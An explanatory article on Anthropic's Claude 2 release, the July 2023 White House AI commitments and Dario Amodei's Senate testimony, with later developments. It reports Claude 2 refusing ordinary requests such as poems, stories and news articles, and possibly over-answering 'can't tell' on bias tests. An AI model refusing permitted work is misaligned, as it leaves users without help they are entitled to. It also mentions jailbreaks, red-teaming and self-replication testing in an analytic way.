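# Anthropic in July 2023: Claude 2, the White House commitments, the Senate testimony and the Frontier Model Forum

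## Anthropic in mid-2023 and the release of Claude 2

On July 11, 2023, the American AI company Anthropic released a new language model, Claude 2. On July 21 it joined six other companies at the White House in making eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate subcommittee on July 25, and the next day Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. All four events concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best then available, though the documents of 2023 each define the term differently. The White House commitments list Claude 2 by name among the models that mark the frontier.

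### The company

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left because they worried that OpenAI was becoming too commercial, according to TIME. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a company pursue a social purpose as well as profit.

Anthropic had raised $1.5 billion by July 2023, and Google had taken a 10% stake, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic announces the second major release of its Claude large language model*. Google's share of the money included $300 million in February, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, and Google also supplied cloud computing. In May Anthropic announced a $450 million round led by the venture firm Spark Capital, with Google also investing.

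According to a funding document that leaked in April, Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and to spend about $1 billion building "Claude-Next", a model ten times more capable than the systems of the day. Its leaders argue that a company has to build powerful AI to learn how to make it safe, but critics dispute this.

### What Anthropic released

On July 11 Anthropic opened a public site, claude.ai, to anyone in the United States and Britain, according to its announcement, *Claude 2* (2023). Until then, only a small number of people could chat with Claude on the web. The site was free, whereas OpenAI charged $20 a month for access to GPT-4, its best model. Businesses could also use Claude 2 through the API, the interface for building a model into their own software, at the same price as the previous version, Claude 1.3.

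Anthropic promoted Claude 2's context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The model accepted prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or around 75,000 words, and could write a few thousand tokens in reply. Business customers had already had a window of this size for two months, though TIME listed it among the model's new capabilities. Anthropic had raised the limit from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 on May 11 and made the longer window available in the API immediately (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). To demonstrate it, Anthropic gave a smaller model, Claude Instant, all of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed to make the narrator a software engineer at Anthropic. The model found the altered line in 22 seconds.

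The change in July was in who could use it. The developer Simon Willison tried the site the next day with a file of 34,000 tokens and got "a workable summary" (Willison, 2023, *Wednesday, 12th July 2023*).

### How Anthropic trained the model

Anthropic began training by having the model predict each next word in a very large body of text it had collected, then adjusting the model's weights according to whether the prediction was right. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

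Anthropic described Claude 2's training text in the model card, its published report on the model's training, abilities, limits and test results. The account of the card here relies mainly on two readings from July 2023: Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile by a company that sells AI governance software, and a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), *AI 20 Code Interpreter and Claude 2.0 for Everyone*. According to the card, as quoted by Credo AI, the text came from the public internet, datasets that Anthropic licensed, and users and crowd workers. It ran to early 2023, and about a tenth of it was not in English. Anthropic did not publish the exact mix.

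A model at this stage will help with nearly anything. In an example TIME used, it would explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi network if asked. Anthropic then refined the model using two techniques.

One was reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, human raters judge them, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes this as the company's general practice. For Claude 2, the raters considered both how useful an answer was and whether it might do harm.

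The other was Anthropic's own invention, constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by written principles. In the wifi case it goes like this:

1. The model answers the question and explains the break-in.
2. A further prompt asks it to criticise that answer, and it points out that the act would be illegal and unethical.
3. The model rewrites the answer in the light of the criticism, and now declines to help.
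4. Anthropic trains the model on a large number of such revised answers, so that it tends to give the revised kind from the start.

A model also judged answers alongside human raters, marking which ones better fitted a list of principles called the "constitution", and training rewarded those answers. The constitution borrows from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also includes more unusual principles, such as preferring the answer that poses less existential risk to the human race.

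Both techniques require a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model that helps more readily will sometimes help with the wrong thing, and one that avoids all harm becomes useless. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told TIME that the company had made several versions of Claude 2 and chosen the one that best met its needs. So Anthropic partly chose the balance in the released model, which matters for the safety results below.

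### Test scores and the comparison with GPT-4

The figures for Claude 1.3 below are Anthropic's, and those for GPT-4 are as Credo AI and TIME reported them.

| Test | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 56.0% | 71.2% | 67% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 85.2% | 88.0% | 92% |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 73.0% | 76.5% | – |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | – | 78.5% | 86.4% |
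| ARC Challenge (school science) | – | 91% | 96.3% |
| GRE verbal, percentile | – | 95th | 99th |
| GRE quantitative, percentile | – | 42nd | 80th |
| GRE writing, percentile | – | 91st | 54th |

Claude 2 made one large gain over its predecessor, in programming, where the share of failed problems fell by about a third. Its other gains were small, as Anthropic largely acknowledged. Daniela Amodei told Fast Company Middle East that the model was "not a step function increase", and DailyAI reported that Anthropic's Sandy Banerjee conceded it was an optimised Claude 1.3. Small gains can still be valuable. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, told TIME that some uses only become practical above a threshold of reliability, and that the improvement in coding was valuable by itself.

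The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable, because the two companies tested their models differently. Testers often put a few solved examples, called "shots", in the prompt before the real question, and more of them usually raises the score. On GSM8k, Claude 2 had no examples and GPT-4 had five. On the science test, Claude 2 had five and GPT-4 had twenty-five. GPT-4 led by four or five points on these tests, but its lead might shrink or vanish if both models were given the same number of examples.

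With the GRE, the American exam for admission to graduate school, the tilt probably runs the other way. Anthropic prompted Claude 2 to reason step by step, which tends to improve results, and TIME reported that Claude 2 saw sample questions where GPT-4 did not. Even with that help Claude 2 reached only the 42nd percentile in the quantitative part. (In its announcement Anthropic rounded this to a performance like that of "the median applicant".)

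MMLU is the cleanest comparison in the table because both models were given five examples. GPT-4 scored eight points higher, so Claude 2 got over 50% more questions wrong. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes about AI tools, considered the two models roughly comparable, with GPT-4 perhaps slightly ahead, and that seems about right. Mowshowitz, who had not yet tried Claude 2, thought it still trailed GPT-4 at coding despite its higher HumanEval score.

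### Was Claude 2 safer than Claude 1.3?

Anthropic included one number about safety in its announcement, saying that Claude 2 was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 in an internal red-teaming evaluation. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave badly or reveal dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran a large set of harmful prompts through each model and scored the answers with an automated test, and staff regularly checked the results by hand.

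Anthropic presumably meant by "2x better" that Claude 2 gave half as many harmful answers. It could have given twice as many harmless ones only if Claude 1.3 had failed on at least half of the prompts, and nobody suggested that it had. The announcement doesn't give either model's rate of harmful answers, so the phrase could describe a fall from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, a difference that would matter a good deal to a customer.

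According to the model card, Anthropic gave Claude 2 a set of 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks from the internet (prompts written to get a model past its safety training). Four of the answers, or 1.2%, counted as harmful, as Gizmodo reported. Banerjee called the set behind the "2x" claim "very large", but it is unclear whether it is the same set.

Mowshowitz noticed a problem with the four flagged answers. As he read the card, Anthropic had inspected them and found that three were false alarms, so the automated scorer was wrong about three of the four answers it flagged. That raises the question of whether anyone read the other 324, because a scorer that raises false alarms could presumably also miss harmful answers. If it missed one in every hundred answers it passed, there would be about three real failures in addition to the one confirmed. The sample is also small.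 A true failure rate anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 3% could plausibly produce four flags in 328 answers, and a fall from eight flags to four on a test of this size might be due to chance.

Anthropic's third piece of evidence pointed the other way. Human raters compared answers from different Claude models, and Anthropic converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Claude 2 scored 46 points above Claude 1.3 for helpfulness, 35 points above it for honesty, and 4 points below it for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of comparisons equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Raters should therefore prefer Claude 2 about 57% of the time for helpfulness, 55% for honesty, and 49.4% for harmlessness.

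A model can be twice as good at avoiding harm on an automated test and still do very slightly worse when raters compare its answers with another model's. The automated test counts harmful answers, so two acceptable answers score the same. In a comparison, the rater always ranks one answer above the other, even when both are safe and one just seems a little less careful. Differences between safe answers could account for most of what a preference score measures.

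All three results can be true together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Claude 1.3 gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts and Claude 2 to 1%, and raters comparing answers to the same prompts preferred the harmless one when only one was harmful, and otherwise chose at random. Claude 2 would win 50.5% of the comparisons, a gain of only three or four Elo points for halving the rate of harmful answers. If raters then chose Claude 2 in one fewer comparison in every hundred, for whatever reason, its score would drop to about −4, which is what Anthropic found.

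The most likely reason for such a lean is the tradeoff Anthropic made when it chose a version to release, because a model that answers more fully gives raters more to object to. This is a guess, and the raters' choices don't show whether it is correct.

The "2x" claim was probably accurate about the test it came from, but it was a poor summary of the results. The announcement called Claude 2 "more harmless" without mentioning that Anthropic's own raters found no such improvement. TIME, which looked at the tests together, called the results mixed. Outsiders could do little to check them, since Anthropic had run nearly all of the tests itself on a model that nobody else could inspect.

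### The trouble with refusals

At the launch, Gizmodo objected that a model that refused every request would pass a harmful-prompt test perfectly, and asked whether Claude 2 was safer or only limited itself more. In Gizmodo's own trial, Claude 2 declined to invent bullying nicknames, as Anthropic would want. It also declined to write a poem, a short story or a news article, though earlier versions had written poetry.

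The bias results at least partly support the objection. Anthropic used BBQ, which tests how far a model's answers follow social stereotypes. Some questions describe two people without giving enough information to answer, so the right reply is "can't tell", but a biased model picks the stereotype. Other questions include the answer in the text. Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on handwritten examples of unbiased replies, showed less bias than any earlier Claude model. But it did worse on the questions that included the answer, and Anthropic suspected that it was declining to respond. A model that says "can't tell" too often will look fair when information is missing but get the other questions wrong. Mowshowitz wanted a version of the test that somehow forced an answer, to separate refusals from plain errors.

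Still, Gizmodo's experience is limited evidence for the objection, since it comes from one outlet's handful of prompts. Willison got a usable summary of a long file a day later, and Anthropic's raters found Claude 2 more helpful than Claude 1.3, which would be surprising if Claude 2 turned most people away. The sensible remedy is to count refusals of harmless requests as errors. Anthropic was doing so by June 2024, when its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reported wrongful refusals separately from justified ones.

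On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Claude 2 scored 69%, against about 60% for GPT-4. Credo AI called this the best known result at the time, but noted that OpenAI had not published an exact figure. The score fits the raters' higher marks for honesty, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles harmful requests, because a model can be truthful about something it should not explain.

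People found jailbreaks within days. Mowshowitz collected reports of them and remarked that the first one was rather simple. Anthropic had not promised a model that couldn't be jailbroken. Daniela Amodei told Fast Company Middle East, "Of course, if you attack it all day, you can probably jailbreak it."

Mowshowitz thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for failing a standard that no developer could meet, but he worried about later models. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether Claude 2 could replicate itself and found no such ability. On his reading, the model passed because nothing a jailbreak might unlock was dangerous enough to matter, so its safety training did not have to withstand jailbreaks. The safety training of a model with really dangerous abilities would have to, and patching each jailbreak as it appears cannot ensure that it does, because there is always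 another one.

### Claude 2.1 and retirement

Anthropic announced Claude 2.1 on November 21, 2023, correcting some of Claude 2's faults (*Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). One of these was in the long context window, the feature Anthropic had advertised most. Anthropic had trained Claude 2 to handle 200,000 tokens but launched it with a limit of 100,000. It acknowledged in the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* that the first version of its long context windows had been unreliable, and that models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text. Claude 2.1 offered the full 200,000 tokens and gave 30% fewer wrong answers about long documents. It was also three to four times less likely to conclude mistakenly that a document supported a claim, although Anthropic described these tests as early.

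The other correction was to honesty. On a set of hard factual questions from Anthropic, Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2. The test scored wrong answers differently from admissions of uncertainty, and much of the gain came from Claude 2.1's readiness to say that it wasn't sure. That is surely better than a wrong answer to a question about the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, but it does not mean that Claude 2.1 gave twice as many correct answers.

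By March 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of the next generation, matched or outperformed Claude 2 on most text-only tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). Anthropic withdrew Claude 1.3 from its API on November 6, 2024, and Claude 2 and 2.1 on July 21, 2025 (Anthropic, *Model deprecations*). The company has promised to preserve its models' weights, but outside researchers can no longer use the API to run the same 328 prompts on Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 and count the harmful answers themselves.

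## The White House voluntary commitments of July 21

Ten days after releasing Claude 2, Anthropic joined Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making promises to the Biden administration about how they would test, protect and describe their AI models. The promises cover safety, security and trust, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

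The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is three pages long and contains eight commitments. Five apply only to models "in scope", a term that excluded every model then on the market.

| Heading | Commitment | Only for models in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-team models, internally and with outsiders | Yes |
| Safety | 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | No |
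| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Yes |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
| Trust | 5. Let users tell when audio or images are AI-generated | Yes |
| Trust | 6. Report publicly on abilities, limits and proper uses | Yes |
| Trust | 7. Do research on risks to society | No |
| Trust | 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | No |

### What the companies promised

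The commitment on red-teaming is the most detailed. For every major public release in scope, the companies promised testing by their own staff and by independent experts, with "significant attention" to five subjects:

- whether the model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it helps people find and exploit weaknesses in software
- what it can do when connected to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
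- whether it can make copies of itself, or "self-replicate"
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination

To test for biological risk, a company might have biologists question the model as someone trying to make a weapon would, then judge whether the answers would help that person more than a library could. A self-replication test checks whether a model could get itself running on another computer without help. The Alignment Research Center had already run such a test on Claude 2.

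The document opens with a general duty to make sure that products are safe before release, but none of its eight commitments sets a threshold at which a company must hold a model back. A company could find that its model helped novices with weapons, publish a discreet account of the finding, release the model and still have met the literal terms of the first commitment.

Under the second commitment, each company would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The text gives the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as an example. Such a forum "can" also share information about dangerous abilities or new ways around safeguards, but the companies did not promise that it would. Five days later, Anthropic and three other signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not members, as GovAI's *Putting New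 AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out, but they could still share information case by case.

To protect model weights, the companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and work with the weights in a secure environment. The insider threat programme had to match the protection that a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards its trade secrets poorly could meet the standard with a weak programme.

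The sixth commitment required companies to publish a report on each significant new model in scope, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This was the only one of the eight commitments that obliged companies to give the public evidence of what they had done. Anthropic had published a model card of roughly this kind for Claude 2 before signing the commitments.

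Two of the remaining four commitments were to offer bounties or prizes for reports of unsafe behaviour, and to watermark audio and images or record their origin. GovAI noticed that the marking commitment apparently left out text, the only output Claude 2 produced. The last two commitments, on societal research and on problems such as cancer and climate change, are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

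### Which models the promises covered

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model. On the day of the announcement, they did not require Anthropic to red-team or publish a report on anything it sold.

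There is a case for exempting existing models, since millions of people had already tried them and unpleasant surprises seemed more likely to come from the next ones. That argument is stronger for red-teaming than for security. The third commitment did not protect the weights of models already in use, though in July 2023 these were the most powerful models in the world and their weights were presumably the ones most worth stealing.

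Claude 3 Opus has a good claim to be the first Claude model covered by the model-specific promises. It was the largest model of the generation that Anthropic launched in March 2024. In the model card, Anthropic reported scores of 86.8% on MMLU, just ahead of GPT-4, and 84.9% on HumanEval, well ahead of GPT-4. Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, probably wasn't covered, because it was a corrected version of Claude 2, which had trailed GPT-4. If Opus was the first, more than seven months passed before the model-specific promises applied to anything Anthropic released.

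Whether the commitments covered Opus depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, they covered Opus and eventually nearly every new model, because even cheap ones overtook GPT-4. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, Opus's status is less clear, since OpenAI had improved GPT-4 in the meantime. The second reading would also have the odd result that a company whose models always came second would never have to issue a report.

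The administration changed the scope rule when it brought in eight more companies on September 12 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House's new text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This makes more sense for the new group, because several members were far from the frontier and might never have had a model in scope under the July wording, if it is read as referring to a moving frontier. The September rule would probably have covered Claude 2.1 if applied to Anthropic.

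Other parts of the September text are looser. Companies had to consider the five red-teaming subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their testing had to be consistent with contractual obligations.

### Who was to check

In the July document, the administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and accepted that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. In its announcement the same day, it promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The commitments were a reasonable stopgap, because a president can collect promises in weeks while Congress can take years to pass a statute, and because promises let companies try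 different methods before lawmakers require one by law. Four days later, Amodei told senators that testing should be mandatory.

The White House named nobody to audit the companies or to act if they fell short of their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this a key design flaw. A company could do nothing, or do part of the work and claim to have done all of it, and still get credit for signing.

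Checking whether the companies kept the commitments was left to anyone who chose to do it. A year later, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. In December 2024 a researcher at the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to ask for a statement on its progress. Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that companies said they were keeping the commitments, while some of their former employees and board members took warnings to lawmakers.

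President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues were the first to check systematically whether the companies had kept their promises. They covered 16 companies: the original seven, the eight that joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the text, then searched for material that the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

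The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Anthropic | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 67% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | 100% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% |
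| Public reporting | 100% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 50% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0% | 35% |

Anthropic received all four watermarking points by default because it made no audio or image models. Without that category, it would have 20 of 26 points, or 77%. Its marks for red-teaming and information sharing are more impressive. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show red-teaming across all the listed risks, and only they had agreements giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models.

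The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for weight security, but the scores in its detailed table average 23%. The whole gap comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with zero but the table gives the full three points. Both averages are poor, and both include companies that barely develop models and so have few weights to guard.

More importantly, the study measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company would score zero if it guarded its weights well but published nothing about it, and could score full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignored. Anthropic's marks depended heavily on wording. It earned the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, mentions a programme for this. It lost the point for limiting access because the same policy describes access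 controls without specifically tying them to model weights.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and that secrecy about security can be legitimate. But at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

The promises are also vague, which makes it hard to judge whether they were kept. The two scorers at first agreed on 76% of the pairs, compared with about half if they had been guessing. For example, they found no evidence that Anthropic had done anything to "advance privacy". Yet in an edition of its commitments page dated November 2024, which it kept editing into 2025, Anthropic stated that it did not train its models on users' prompts by default. By July 2026 it was instead telling customers that they could opt out of such training. That looks like a step backwards,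 but it is hard to call it a breach of a promise "generally" to advance privacy.

The scores also cannot show what difference the commitments made. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to the first group's ordinary business. That seems likely for Anthropic, whose published tests of Claude 2 predate the commitments.

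### The text leaves Anthropic's website

Wang and colleagues singled out Anthropic for praise for keeping a public page that matched each of its voluntary promises to what the company had done about it. When the page appeared, it covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

In early March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from that page. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, noticed and complained in posts on X. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the deleted promises included those on sharing information about risks and on research into bias and discrimination, while a separate pledge on sexual-abuse images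 stayed up. The timing raised suspicion because Trump had recently revoked Biden's order and called for AI "free from ideological bias".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread that the removal was unintentional. "This isn't a change in substance," he wrote, adding that the company was working on a fix and still followed the commitments. Anthropic later restored the White House commitments, listing them fourth among eight sets of promises on the page dated August 28, 2025.

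Clark's account is plausible because Anthropic restored the entry under an administration that had no interest in it. Still, the Midas Project had a point. These promises bind a company only as long as it says they do, so a silent deletion looks like a withdrawal. Anthropic explained the change only after outsiders noticed it.

### How long the promises last

The companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The September signatories accepted the same clause. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether a law on one subject releases a company from one promise or from all eight. Because a law only has to cover substantially the same issues, it could replace a promise that was stricter.

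California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, with fines for violations. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 to comply with the law. Anthropic says the framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents. These subjects are similar to those of the first, third and sixth commitments. SB 53 has no equivalent of the commitments on bug bounties, watermarking or using AI to help address society's greatest challenges.

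The European Union's AI Act requires some of what the companies promised the White House. It mandates adversarial testing and cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. It also requires AI-generated content, including text, to be marked, which goes further than the American commitment. Anthropic's explanations of its position on watermarking have changed accordingly. In August 2025 it said that watermarks were mostly for images, which it did not make, and in July 2026 it wrote that it was preparing to comply with the law. But much of the documentation the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers, not to the public, and the Act applies only to models on the European market.

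The commitments as a whole have not expired, and they may never do so, because a regulation is unlikely to require companies to help cure cancer. The two laws have arguably superseded the promises on testing, model weights and reporting, at least for the largest companies, but neither is the federal legislation that the White House had in mind in 2023.

There is also some doubt about how much the successors add. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that lawmakers built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, giving them legal weight but leaving both the substance and the verification to the companies. On that view, a company can now be fined for breaking rules it still writes itself. The 2023 text at least gave every signatory the same list of dangers to test for.

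Anthropic still keeps a voluntary policy, which it revised in February 2026, alongside the compliance document. The policy covers practices that it thinks should go beyond the law. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 reviewers for an industry-wide safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at set danger thresholds. The 2023 commitments did not include a promise to pause. Anthropic ranked first in the index, with a C+.

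## Dario Amodei's Senate testimony of July 25

Four days after the White House announcement, Amodei asked a Senate subcommittee to require by law some of what Anthropic had just promised to do voluntarily. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other two witnesses were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who did some of the research behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Blumenthal welcomed the White House commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

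### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Amodei began with an obvious question: if he thought the risks were so severe, why develop the technology at all? He gave three answers in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023):

- If people can reduce the risks, AI will bring great benefits, such as faster progress against cancer and cheaper energy.
- If the United States gave up the technology, its adversaries would gain the power that came with it.
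- The best defences against powerful AI often use powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn of what is coming.

The point about adversaries is a reason for some American company to build frontier models, and OpenAI and Google were already doing so. Only the point about defences is a reason for Anthropic in particular to build them, so the case for Anthropic doing so depends largely on whether its work at the frontier reduces the danger more than it adds by pushing the frontier forward.

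The usual objection is that one more competitor makes the race worse. Lennart Heim told TIME that month that commercial pressure or national rivalry could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Amodei has argued, then and since, that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, explains how this works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon take an interest in it. He also conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field".

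Critics had become much harsher by then. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first" and accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. They included people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go as fast as possible, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement on what it should do instead.

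The complaint about pledges mainly concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, two months after the hearing. The policy set thresholds of dangerous ability and required stricter safeguards at each one. It committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports the Center's charge that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised the policy in February 2026.

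Amodei's best evidence is a list of decisions that he says cost Anthropic money. The company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). In November, after dropping the promise to pause, it chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

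These sacrifices are evidence against the charge that safety is only branding. But the race to the top also requires other companies to follow, and there is less evidence that they have. By July 2026, Anthropic and three of its rivals had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the objection differently in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posting as So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it could be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others, but he thought anyone who did so had a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that forced the choice. By that standard, what Amodei asked of Congress matters as much as what Anthropic did with its own models.

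### How fast he said AI was moving

Amodei told the senators that the pace of progress was the most important thing to understand about AI. He measured a system's power roughly by multiplying three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each quantity but did not combine the three rates.

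| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2× | 5× |
| Speed of each chip, per year | 1.4× (doubling every two years) | 2× |
| Effectiveness of algorithms, per year | 2× | 2× |
| Combined, per year | about 6× | 20× |
| Combined, over two years | 32× | 400× |
| Combined, over three years | about 180× | 8,000× |

The two estimates are far apart by the third year, mostly because of the number of chips, which depends on how much companies are willing to spend. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, according to TIME. If the price per chip stayed constant, doubling the number of chips every year for three years would raise that to at least $800 million, and multiplying it by five every year would raise it to more than $12 billion.

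Later estimates fall inside his range. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. That figure reflects the number of chips, their speed and the length of training. In a separate study that year, its researchers found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means algorithms improved nearly threefold a year. Together, the two estimates imply growth of about 11 to 14 times a year.

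These figures describe what goes into a model, and a model's intelligence does not grow in proportion to its inputs. Researchers use equations called scaling laws to predict a model's performance from the computation used to train it. Daniela Amodei told TIME that Claude 2 had fitted the predicted trend. But scaling laws predict average scores across many tests better than they predict when a model will acquire a particular ability, such as giving useful help to someone making a weapon.

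In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His 2023 formula has no separate term for AI's contribution, which would presumably appear as faster improvement in algorithms. He had estimated that improvement at a steady factor of two.

### The biology study and its forecast

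Amodei divided the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, were already present. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI might become good enough at science and engineering that people could use it to cause large-scale destruction. The long-term risk was that autonomous systems might escape human control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He considered this "at least potentially real" but hard to legislate for directly, and suggested that governments practise on more imminent risks.

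Amodei spent most of his time on medium-term risks, especially in biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. Some steps require expertise that isn't available on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep the public safe. The experts found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Based on a "straightforward extrapolation", Amodei said there was a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

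Anthropic did not publish its data or a full account of its method. There are good reasons for secrecy on this subject, and Amodei offered senators private briefings. He also said that all the officials who had already heard the results found them "disquieting". But the public could not tell what counted as filling in a step, or how much better the newest models were than older ones. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the estimate of two to three years was reasonable, since it was an extrapolation from that rate of improvement.

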